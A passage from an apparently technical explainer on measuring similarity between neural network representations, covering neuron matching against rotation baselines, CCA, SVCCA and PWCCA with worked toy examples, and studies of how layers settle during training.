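The best match among several hundred candidates will have some correlation with a neuron even if the match means nothing, so we should compare the correlations above with a baseline. One useful baseline is to rotate one network's activations at random and repeat the matching. The rotation keeps the geometry but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. If neurons are arbitrary axes, these mixtures should match the other network's neurons just as well as the original neurons did.

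Semi-matching has a further problem when layers differ in width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give an example with two networks, X and Y, whose neurons are entirely dissimilar to each other's, and a wider network, Z, that contains copies of both sets. Semi-matching gives X and Y each a perfect score with Z, although they score zero with each other. Their alternative, soft matching, gives each layer a total weight of 1, shared equally among its neurons. Each neuron can divide its weight among several partners, and the method finds the division that gives the highest average correlation. Z then scores 0.5 with both X and Y. For layers of equal width, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

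Khosla and Williams used this score to measure similarity as they rotated one network's activations by gradually larger amounts. Similarity fell steadily in early and late layers, even between networks with different designs or training data. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) applied a full random rotation to larger networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the lowest and highest one-to-one matching scores across the convolutional layers of each design, for two networks with different starting weights.

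| Design | Original neurons | After rotating one network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The original neurons scored 3% to 202% higher than the rotated ones, depending on the layer. (Kapoor and colleagues call these figures drops, but a positive score can't drop by more than 100% and stay positive.) Neurons in these networks clearly match better than random axes do. But a rotated layer can still score as high as 0.74, so a high matching score alone is weak evidence that two networks share neurons.

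Averages over a whole layer can also hide a mixture of good and bad matches. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, let some neurons go unmatched. In one simulation, they compared two candidate networks with a reference network of 100 neurons. The first candidate contained all 100 plus 60 neurons of noise, and the second contained 80 of the 100 plus 20 others. Soft matching, which must match every neuron, scored the second higher (0.415 to 0.339), while partial matching scored the first higher (0.715 to 0.645). The researchers then applied partial matching to two ResNet18s and generated the image that most excites each neuron. The images were nearly identical for the best-matched pairs and clearly different for the worst. Rotation lowered the score even among the best-matched neurons.

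Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two claims about a network's axes. The axes are privileged if the network works better with them than with arbitrary ones, and convergent if separately trained networks arrive at the same ones. They found good evidence that the axes are privileged. Like Godfrey and colleagues, they rotated a layer of a trained image network, froze it and retrained the rest, but then did the same to each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random weights.

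Their evidence on convergence was mostly negative. The average correlation after one-to-one matching stayed nearly constant, and far from 1, as they widened a ResNet20 up to 32 times. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla instead report that untrained networks scored lower on every measure they used. The two experiments differ in their networks and in the exact score, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

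The rotation results don't contradict Brown and colleagues' findings, because two networks can share axes more than chance would predict and still be far from having the same neurons. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, neurons in the later layers matched much better.

### When must neurons agree?

One likely reason for special axes is that a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs changes which values it sets to zero. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) supports this with experiments on small autoencoders, and traces the alignment of features with neurons to such design choices. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result for an idealised classifier. They assume that several independent, non-negative factors generate the data, and that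 the layer has exactly one neuron per factor. If activations can't be negative and the network keeps them as small as possible, each neuron in the best solution encodes exactly one factor. The neurons of two such networks would then match one-to-one, apart from order and scale. Without those constraints, neurons can encode mixtures of factors.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts from agreement between whole layers. Suppose that a linear map (plus a constant) turns the inputs to network A's ReLUs into the inputs to network B's, and that another such map relates the next layer. Each ReLU puts a bend in the function where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't create or remove a bend, so B must bend wherever A does. Some neuron in B must therefore have an input that crosses zero at exactly the same points as the input to A's neuron, and is a fixed multiple of it.

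The argument covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that their inputs fall on both sides of zero and the next layer gives them some weight. This leads to a lower bound:

share of A's neurons with a match ≥ m / d,

where d is the width of A's layer and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can do the task equally well. If the task needs at least 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60% must match. Harder tasks need more neurons, so they force more agreement.

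The fixed multiple can be negative. For example, one ReLU might receive z while the other receives −z, so the two are never active together. If z follows a normal distribution centred on zero, their activations have a correlation of about −0.47, so even a search that ignores the sign of the correlation could miss a pair that counts as matched under the theorem.

By a second theorem, networks that agree at the final layer also agree at the earlier ones, provided that they have no redundant neurons. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weights, but Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training doesn't pick weights at random and could conceivably favour them. They also prove versions for approximate agreement, but haven't calculated the constants in them, so the theory doesn't yet predict how many neurons should match in a real network. Li and colleagues found many unmatched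 neurons, but this doesn't refute the theory, because their networks may not have met its conditions.

### Transformers

The evidence for shared axes is weaker in transformers. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla found that rotation made no detectable difference to matching scores between vision transformers. They used the activations that summarise the whole image. These belong to the residual stream, the transformer's main channel, which can be rotated without changing the output. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems therefore predict no special axes there, but they do predict special axes for the neurons inside each block, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

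*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looked for such neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights. For each neuron, it took the highest correlation with any neuron in another model, subtracted the highest correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated copy of that model's activations, and averaged the result over the models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same approach to track five smaller models through training, and called a neuron universal if this excess was above 0.5. This threshold is demanding, since a neuron that correlates at 0.4 with its best rotated match must correlate above 0.9 with an actual neuron.

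The axes of the residual stream may not be entirely arbitrary either. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied the hidden states of 12 language models from six families on 627 sentences. They paired neurons by absolute correlation, ignoring sign, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was in the same direction for all 12 pairs of models, so it is probably real, but a correlation of 0.27 means that one neuron accounts for only about 7% of the variance in its partner. Even two models of the same design that differed only in their random seed reached 0.30.

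## How does canonical correlation compare whole layers?

Neuron matching can miss agreement between two networks if one spreads information over several neurons and the other keeps it in a single neuron. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows for this by comparing weighted sums of neurons. Harold Hotelling introduced the method in 1936 to relate any two sets of measurements. Researchers had used it to compare models with recorded brain activity and to build word representations across languages before Raghu and colleagues applied it to the layers of deep networks in 2017.

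### Choosing the weights

Canonical correlation starts with two centred activation matrices, X with p columns and Y with q columns. A weighted sum of X's columns, using a vector w of p weights, gives Xw, which has one number per input, like the activation vector of a single neuron. A weighted sum of Y's columns, using a vector v of q weights, gives Yv.

CCA finds the w and v that give Xw and Yv the highest possible correlation, called the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the pair of sums with the next highest correlation, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. Without this requirement, the search would return the first pair again. The process continues until there are as many correlations as neurons in the smaller layer, assuming none of those neurons is redundant.

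The correlation depends on three covariance matrices. Sxx = XᵀX/n describes how the neurons of X vary together, Syy = YᵀY/n does the same for Y, and Sxy = XᵀY/n describes how the neurons of X vary with those of Y. In these terms,

ρ = wᵀSxy v / √(wᵀSxx w × vᵀSyy v).

The numerator is the covariance of the two sums, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

The denominator makes this hard to maximise directly, because neurons in the same layer usually correlate with each other. The standard remedy is whitening, a change of coordinates after which every direction in a layer has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates correlate. We set w = Sxx^(−1/2) a and v = Syy^(−1/2) b, and the formula becomes

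ρ = aᵀMb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where M = Sxx^(−1/2) Sxy Syy^(−1/2).

The problem can be solved with a singular value decomposition, which factors M as UΛVᵀ. U and V each have columns of length 1 that are at right angles to one another, and Λ holds the singular values, from largest to smallest. For vectors a and b of length 1, aᵀMb is largest when a is the first column of U and b is the first column of V, and its value is then the first singular value. The second columns give the second canonical correlation, and so on. Because the columns are at right angles, the corresponding sums are uncorrelated, as the method requires.

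In the toy pair, Sxx and Syy both have 2/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 elsewhere, while Sxy has −1/9 on the diagonal and −2/9 elsewhere. M then has zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and both of its singular values are 1. One choice of pairs matches h1 + h2 with −(g1 + g2), and h1 − h2 with g1 − g2. The second pair is the two networks' outputs.

The toy pair scored −0.5 under signed neuron matching but gets a perfect score under CCA, because CCA can give a neuron a negative weight. CCA therefore ignores the sign of a correlation, even when the network's nonlinearity wouldn't allow a neuron to change sign.

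### Only the span counts

CCA finds the same correlations if we replace X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Any sum Xw equals XA times the weights A⁻¹w, and any sum XAv equals X times the weights Av, so CCA searches the same set of sums in both cases. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of a tutorial by the researchers who developed SVCCA, tests this by multiplying the activations of 100 artificial neurons by a random matrix. CCA finds a mean correlation of 1.0000 between the original and transformed neurons.

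Kornblith and colleagues give a shorter route to the same result. They use a matrix Qx, whose columns are any orthonormal basis for the span of X's columns, and a matrix Qy, defined the same way for Y. The canonical correlations are the singular values of QxᵀQy, so they depend only on the two spans. They are also the cosines of the angles between the spans, an interpretation that *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) traces to Hotelling's own paper. A correlation of 1 means the spans share a direction, and a correlation of 0 means the paired directions are at right angles.

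This also explains why the toy pair's perfect score is uninformative. Two large subspaces of a small space have to intersect, as two planes through the origin do in three dimensions. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) shows that with n inputs, at least p + q − n of the correlations equal 1 if that number is positive. Centring removes one dimension, so the minimum becomes p + q − (n − 1). For the toy pair this is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so both correlations had to be 1. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) calls the largest correlation "useless" in this situation, since it equals 1 whatever the true relation is.

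Canonical correlation can find chance agreement between layers even when there are many more inputs than neurons. A tutorial on notebook.community generated random activations for two unrelated layers, one with 100 neurons and the other with 50, over 2,000 inputs. Their mean correlation was 0.21. The tutorial recommends using at least five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, and this example had twenty times as many as the larger layer had neurons. It is therefore worth following the tutorial's other recommendation as well, to compute a baseline from unrelated data of the same size.

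### SVCCA

Whitening gives every direction in a layer a variance of 1, including directions in which the activations hardly vary. If those directions are mostly noise, CCA counts the noise as much as anything else. Raghu and colleagues argued that this is the usual situation in neural networks, and proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to deal with it:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each centred layer, and keep the fewest leading directions that together explain 99% of its variance.
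2. Run CCA on the directions kept.
3. Average the resulting correlations.

If m is the number of directions kept in whichever layer keeps fewer, the score is

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017) illustrates the result with two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The two most active neurons in one network had no clear counterparts among the two most active in the other. But the directions within each of the first two SVCCA pairs were nearly identical, and their values changed at the boundaries between classes.

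The 99% rule is ambiguous. The main text of the SVCCA paper applies it to variance, while the appendix applies it to the sum of the singular values. Variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, so the leading directions have a smaller share of the plain sum than of the variance. The appendix's rule therefore keeps at least as many directions, and often more.

By dropping directions, SVCCA also loses some of the invariance that Raghu and colleagues wanted, because an invertible linear map can shrink an important direction until its share of the variance falls below the threshold. In toy network A, h1 − h2 accounts for 25% of the variance and determines the output. If we shrink the activations tenfold along that direction and increase the next weights to compensate, the output stays the same, but the direction's share falls to 0.3% and SVCCA discards it. Kornblith and colleagues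 therefore list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear maps only if it keeps the same subspace after the map.

Raghu and colleagues saw a mild version of this in trained networks. Batch normalisation layers shift and rescale each neuron, so plain CCA should give such a layer a score of 1 with the layer before it. The SVCCA score was slightly lower because the rescaling had changed which directions explained 99% of the variance.

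Raghu and colleagues' other argument for the first step is less convincing. They imagine a layer A with 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, with 200 each. Both B and C contain all of A's dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA with A can't distinguish B from C, because all 50 correlations equal 1 for both. They say the decomposition can, and it does keep a different number of directions for each. But the SVCCA score is the same for both, because it averages over the smaller number of directions in each pair of layers, which is 50 either way. More generally, a narrow layer gets a perfect score with any wider layer that contains it.

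### PWCCA

A cut-off fully counts a direction just above the threshold and ignores one just below it. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed keeping all the directions and weighting each by how much of the layer it accounts for. They had found that many canonical directions were still changing after a network's performance had levelled off, and took these to be noise that the network didn't need.

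Let hᵢ be the ith weighted sum from X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the activation vector of the jth neuron of X. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives the ith correlation the weight

αᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, xₚ⟩|,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The weight is large if many neurons vary strongly along hᵢ. The score is the weighted average of the correlations:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

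The weights come only from X, so the score can change if we swap the two layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. When Kornblith and colleagues tested the measure, they added the scores from both directions.

Taking the weights from X also affects which transformations leave the score unchanged. Applying an invertible linear map to Y changes neither the correlations nor the weights, so the score stays the same. Applying one to X generally changes the weights, and even a rotation can do so. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the weights, because each weight is a sum over all the neurons, so Klabunde and colleagues seem to be mistaken in listing PWCCA as sensitive to neuron order.

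PWCCA is closely related to the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y can explain. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the dot products and the correlations in PWCCA gives this share, assuming that X is no wider than Y. The share is asymmetric because one layer may predict another well without the reverse being true.

To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers that shared a known amount of signal. Each layer had 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried a random signal, and the rest carried weaker random noise. The second layer contained a rotated copy of the first layer's signal and its own independent noise. A good measure should find the shared signal however much noise there is.

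The plain mean of the correlations fell sharply as the share of noise grew. With 20 signal dimensions out of 200, only a tenth of the correlations are perfect, and the rest reflect chance. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA did best. Morcos and colleagues describe PWCCA as "largely robust" to the amount of noise.

The formula suggests that this robustness has limits. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for the signal. In the noisiest setting, the noise makes up only 8% of the variance. By a rough calculation, however, the 180 noise directions get nearly three quarters of the total weight, because PWCCA sums absolute values and many small ones add up. The squared version would give them only 8%.

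The test also assumes that noise is weaker than signal. Morcos and colleagues justify this by noting that removing small weights from a network usually does little harm, but small weights are not the same as low-variance activations. The tutorial on notebook.community calls both SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics and warns that the assumption may fail for saturating nonlinearities such as the sigmoid.

Morcos and colleagues also considered Bartlett's test, an older method for estimating how many of the correlations are significant, so that one can average only those. They set it aside because it has to be run repeatedly and takes a lot of computation.

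### A noisy direction, worked by hand

The three measures can give very different scores to the same layers. Take eight inputs and three patterns of activity across them:

- s = (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1)
- r = (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1)
- t = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)

The patterns s, r and t each give one value for each of eight inputs. Each has a mean of zero, and no two of them correlate. Network C has two neurons, with activations 10s and r, and network D has two, with activations 10s and t. The networks share a strong signal, s, and each has a weak direction of its own, r in C and t in D. Eight inputs are enough that no canonical correlation has to equal 1.

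The canonical correlations are 1 for the shared signal and 0 for the weak directions, so the plain mean is 0.5. Without the weak neurons, it would be 1. SVCCA drops the weak directions because the signal alone explains 100/101 of the variance, just over the 99% threshold, so its score is 1. PWCCA gives the signal ten times the weight of the weak direction, so its score is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Network E, which replaces D in this comparison, has neurons with activations s and 10t. Its activations have the same span as D's, but they vary most along t, a direction that C lacks.

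| Measure | C and D | C and E |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlations | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from C | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| PWCCA, weights from the other network | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Plain CCA can't distinguish D from E. SVCCA gives C and E a score of zero, because it keeps only s from C and only t from E. PWCCA gives them either 0.91 or 0.09, depending on which network supplies the weights. Reporting only one number would be misleading, because nearly everything in C is also in E but very little of E is in C.

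The SVCCA score for C and D also depends on how we interpret the 99% rule. The singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the signal accounts for only 91% of their sum. Under the appendix's rule, SVCCA therefore keeps both directions, and the score falls to 0.5, the same as the plain mean.

PWCCA has a similar problem, because not everyone computes the weights the same way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets each weight to the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ over the inputs, and attributes this formula to the original code. If every hᵢ has the same length, as in the derivation above, these weights barely reflect variance. In this example they would be equal, and PWCCA would also give 0.5. Two published scores under the same name may therefore not be comparable.

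### Trained layers

The tutorial on notebook.community applies these measures to two networks trained separately on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It compares their second hidden layers, which have 500 neurons each, on 10,000 test images. As a baseline, it repeats each calculation with random numbers in place of the activations.

| Measure | Trained layers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
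| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers score from 0.41 to 0.96, so a score means little unless we know how the researchers combined the correlations and what score unrelated data would get. Averaging only the highest correlations gives 0.96, but it also raises the baseline for unrelated data to 0.41. SVCCA separates the trained layers from the random ones most clearly.

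However, the tutorial's version of SVCCA keeps 20 directions, which account for about 51% of the sum of the singular values, instead of following the 99% rule. PWCCA doesn't require choosing how many directions to keep, which may be why it has remained in use. Google's code for both methods, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), has been read-only since January 2023, but *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) still uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with external properties.

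Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers average either the correlations or their squares. Squaring reduces small correlations proportionally more than large ones, so it suppresses chance agreement. For the random layers in the first row, the expected mean square is about 0.05, compared with a mean correlation of 0.19.

### 25 directions out of 512

If SVCCA finds the directions that matter, a network should still work when we keep only those. Raghu and colleagues tested this by training two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They used SVCCA to rank the directions that a given layer had in common across the two networks. They then projected the layer's activations onto the first k directions, which removes everything else, and ran the rest of the network without retraining it.

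In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few directions and then levelled off. Raghu and colleagues also tried keeping only some of the neurons, chosen either at random or for having the highest activations, but both methods needed far more than 25 neurons to do as well.

They then tested whether each useful direction belongs to a single neuron. They projected the activations onto the leading directions, then onto a limited number of neurons chosen for their importance to those directions. Even 100 neurons could not preserve the accuracy that the first 20 directions had given. Those directions must therefore involve at least five neurons each on average, which helps explain why matching neurons one to one leaves so many without partners.

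This is good evidence that the layer uses far fewer dimensions than it has neurons, but weaker evidence that comparing two networks is needed to find them. Both alternatives kept individual neurons, so they were at a disadvantage if the useful directions mix neurons. A stricter comparison would be with the layer's own first 25 principal components, which can be computed without a second network. It is also not very surprising that 25 dimensions are enough for a late layer that only has to separate ten classes.

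A further experiment by Raghu and colleagues supports this doubt. They used SVCCA directions to compress several layers in succession, replacing each layer's activations with their projection onto the leading directions. Directions found by comparing a layer with its own network's outputs worked better than directions found by comparing two networks. Using the better directions, they reduced each of the last five layers to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy.

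### Convolutional layers

For convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues choose between the two layouts described earlier by whether positions in the two layers match up. In the same layer of two networks, corresponding positions cover the same patch of the image, so each position can count as an extra input. Positions in different layers have no natural correspondence, so each position of each channel has to count as a separate neuron.

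The shape of the activation matrix depends heavily on whether positions are treated as inputs or as neurons. notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a companion to the tutorial above, uses a layer with 64 channels on a 16-by-16 grid and 1,000 test images. Treating positions as inputs gives 256,000 rows and 64 columns. That is plenty of rows for CCA, although they are not independent because neighbouring patches overlap. Treating positions as neurons gives 1,000 rows and 16,384 columns. With so many more neurons than inputs, ordinary CCA would give almost any two such layers a perfect score.

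The second layout is also expensive, because CCA would need a covariance matrix with 16,384 rows and columns. Raghu and colleagues found a shortcut using the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it doesn't change the canonical correlations. But it does simplify the covariance matrix, because activations at different frequencies become uncorrelated under two conditions:

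- The dataset contains every shifted version of every image, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge.
- All the layers below are convolutional or pooling layers that treat the edges in the same way.

The covariance matrix then splits into one small block per frequency. The example has 256 blocks of 64 by 64, which together have 1/256 as many entries as the full matrix. By Raghu and colleagues' estimate of how the amount of computation grows, this takes about 4,000 times less computation, not counting the transform itself. This made it possible to apply the method to networks trained on ImageNet. Splitting the matrix should also reduce the problem of forced perfect scores, because each block involves only 64 channels and is estimated from 1,000 images.

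Real datasets don't contain every shift of every image, so the shortcut is an approximation. Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of an ImageNet network without adding any shifted images and found that the correlations between frequencies were small but not zero.

The companion tutorial recommends two simpler methods for grids of different sizes. The first averages each channel over all its positions, which leaves one number per channel and image, as Morcos and colleagues did when they compared image networks. This takes little compute and works for any two grids, but it discards all information about where in the image a channel responded. The second interpolates the smaller grid up to the size of the larger one and then treats positions as inputs. This keeps the spatial information, but it assumes that the same relative position in both grids corresponds to the same part of the image.

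## What did correlation measures show about how networks learn?

Similarity measures can also compare a network with its own earlier states. Researchers save copies of the network (checkpoints) during training and run the same inputs through each copy. They then compare a layer's activations at each checkpoint with that layer's activations at the end of training. The similarity score always finishes at 1 because the last comparison is between the layer's final activations and themselves. Layers can differ in how early their scores get close to 1, and researchers describe a layer that gets there early as having settled, or converged.

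### Layers near the input settle first

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to follow two image networks during training on CIFAR-10. One was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was a residual network, in which skip connections add a block's input to its output. They could compare every layer at every checkpoint with every layer of the finished network because SVCCA, unlike some earlier methods, doesn't require training an extra network for each comparison. In both networks, the layers near the input broadly settled before the later ones. They found the same order in a stacked LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, trained to predict the next word.

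This pattern is known as bottom-up convergence. Raghu and colleagues note that the very top layers are an exception, which the labels probably explain. The last layer outputs one number for each of the ten classes, so a network that already classifies most images correctly must produce numbers much like those of the fully trained network. Consistent with this explanation, when they trained the convolutional network twice from different starting weights, the first and last layers of the two networks were similar, while the middle layers differed more.

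The activations of lower layers settle first partly because of how networks are built. A layer computes its activations from the output of the layer below, so a change in a lower layer usually changes the activations above it, even if the upper layer's weights stay fixed. An upper layer's activations can settle first only if its weights compensate for the changes below. The bottom-up order is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that lower layers learn first.

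### Freeze Training

Updating layers that have already settled has little benefit, so Raghu and colleagues proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating layers one at a time, starting from the input, at evenly spaced times. In a ten-layer network, the first layer's weights stay fixed after 10% of training, the second layer's after 20%, and so on. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks instead of single layers.

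The schedule saves computation in the backward pass, the part of each training step that works out how to change the weights. This pass runs from the output towards the input and can stop at the lowest layer still in training. If all ten layers require the same amount of computation, the schedule removes 45% of the backward computation. The forward pass still runs through every layer, so if the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the total saving is about 30%.

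Freeze Training also seemed to improve accuracy on new images, in results averaged over ten runs. Raghu and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, which ends training before a network overfits, except that here each layer stops at a different time. This is encouraging, but it comes from two networks on one small dataset. They also froze the layers on a fixed schedule, not based on SVCCA scores, so the experiment doesn't show that each layer had settled by the time they froze it.

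SVCCA scores couldn't have set the schedule during the same run, because they compare a layer with its final state, which doesn't exist until training ends. *FreezeOut* (2017), which appeared in the same month as SVCCA, lowers each layer's learning rate (the size of its weight updates) to zero on a preset schedule. Later methods mostly use signals other than SVCCA scores. *AutoFreeze* (2021) used SVCCA to confirm bottom-up convergence while fine-tuning BERT, an early transformer, on two text datasets, but its rule for choosing which layers to freeze depends on how much the size of their gradients is changing.

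*Egeria* (2022) applied PWCCA to a 56-layer residual network after training and estimated that freezing each layer once it was stable could in theory save 45% of the computation. In practice, freezing layers too early lowered the final accuracy. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes newer ways of choosing when to freeze, including one that uses an attention mechanism. Storing the frozen layers' outputs would avoid their forward pass as well, but the paper still calls this a "hypothetical solution".

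### Directions that keep changing

Morcos and colleagues designed PWCCA after finding that many directions keep changing once performance has levelled off. They had compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end, looking at the individual canonical correlations instead of their average. In both convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and LSTMs trained on the text collections Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, many correlations were still well short of 1 when performance had almost reached its final level.

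They then tested whether the directions that settle early stay settled:

1. Compare a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, using CCA.
2. Take the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest.
3. Measure how strongly each group correlates with the layer at other points in training.

The 100 most converged directions, which Morcos and colleagues call signal, remained stable, while the 100 least converged, which they call noise, soon became uncorrelated with the layer.

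Up to the halfway point of training, the two groups differ partly because of how the researchers chose them. That choice did not guarantee that the stable directions would remain stable afterwards, so the second half of training tests whether they do.

Calling the other directions noise is harder to justify. Accuracy could stay constant because the network doesn't use them, or because later layers adjust as they change. Accuracy also measures only whether the network's top answer is correct, so a direction could affect the network's confidence without affecting accuracy. A more direct test would be to remove the unstable directions and see whether accuracy falls, much as Raghu and colleagues did when they cut a 512-neuron layer down to 25 directions.

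### Five clusters among 200 networks

Similarity scores can also show whether different training settings lead to different results. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, with different starting weights and learning rates, and compared the eighth layer of every pair. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, and one cluster was very different from the other four. All the networks had similar training loss (the error that training minimises), and many had similar test accuracy, so these measures alone would not have revealed many of the differences.

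Earlier work had grouped the same networks by their error on new data and by how well they kept working as researchers deleted more and more of their filters. Those groups were almost the same as the CCA clusters. Because the earlier test was unrelated to CCA, this agreement is good evidence that the clusters aren't an artefact of the method. The finding that there were five clusters is less informative, because a few widely spaced learning rates would tend to produce separate groups. Morcos and colleagues also don't establish what distinguishes the networks in one cluster from those in another.

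Networks that solve a task in the same way can still fall into separate clusters. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three simple tasks, varying the design, activation function, number of neurons, strength of the penalty on large weights, and random seed. The networks clustered by design and activation function when compared using SVCCA. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers' tables of similarities between inputs, gave similar clusters.

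The networks had much more in common when Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their fixed points, the states in which a network's activity does not change while its input is constant. In one task, a network had to remember the latest value of each of three signals, which could be either +1 or −1. Networks of every design solved it in essentially the same way, with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values. Their SVCCA scores still varied with the network's design.

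In another task, a trained network that used the tanh activation function was more similar to untrained networks than to a trained network that used ReLU. The effect can be even stronger in language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 of them on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Training had made the models less alike, so a high score between two trained networks is evidence of shared learning only if it exceeds the score for untrained ones.

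### What counts as settled?

Whether a layer counts as settled can depend on the measure. Network C from the previous section has two neurons with activations 10s and r, where s and r are uncorrelated patterns. Suppose these are its final activations, and halfway through training they were s and 10r. The layer contains the same two patterns at both times, but their relative sizes have reversed.

| Measure | Similarity between the halfway and final states |
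|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0 |
| CKA (linear version) | 0.02 |

The layer had settled by halfway through training according to the first two measures, but had hardly begun to settle according to the other two. Batch normalisation makes such changes possible in real networks because it usually gives each neuron its own trainable scale. Under SVCCA, a batch normalisation layer nearly duplicates the layer before it, so its curve over training is not independent evidence about the order in which layers settle.

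A layer's width affects its average correlation in two opposite ways. Wider layers start from a higher baseline because chance agreement grows with the number of neurons (the squared correlations between two unrelated layers of p neurons average about p/n for n inputs). But wider layers may also have more directions that the network doesn't need, which can keep an unweighted average low until late in training. Later layers are often wider, so they might seem to settle slowly even if everything useful in them had settled early.

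The evidence from LSTMs counts against that explanation, at least for those networks. Morcos and colleagues found bottom-up convergence in shallow and deeper LSTMs using PWCCA. In the deeper one, the result changed noticeably with the unweighted mean, which they consider less accurate. If unneeded directions had created the pattern, giving them less weight should have weakened it. The order also appeared, with more noise, with cosine and Euclidean distance. These simpler measures can work here because each neuron keeps its place in the layer throughout training, so neurons don't need to be matched first.

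A falling learning rate can also make a layer look settled. Many training schedules reduce the rate towards the end, and a layer that can barely change will stay close to its final state. For this reason, Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, mostly used a small constant learning rate. They trained image networks for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and used CKA to compare a layer at many pairs of epochs, instead of only with its final state.

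Their method reveals a problem with the original design, which can't distinguish a layer that learned early from one that hardly learned at all. The first layer of an 18-layer residual network had high CKA scores throughout training, including with its random starting state. When they trained the network with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the first layer drifted back towards that state late in training. The drift didn't occur with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or in narrower networks. It also disappeared when they changed a setting to effectively turn off Adam's adjustments, which is good evidence that the drift requires them.

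Sharon and Dar checked this with a second measure. They trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations at each epoch and counted how often the classifiers from two epochs gave the same answer. The first layer changed more by this measure than by CKA, and its return towards the random state was only temporary.

The order of settling also depends on the network's design. The layers of a vision transformer changed in step with one another, whereas those of the residual network did not. Sharon and Dar attribute this to the transformer's skip connections, although residual networks have skip connections too. The transformer, like networks trained with SGD, also had more abrupt changes between periods of relative stability. Sharon and Dar link these periods to phases of learning, such as one in which the network memorises unusual examples. This link is somewhat circular, because they marked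 the start of that phase by hand, partly from the CKA diagrams.

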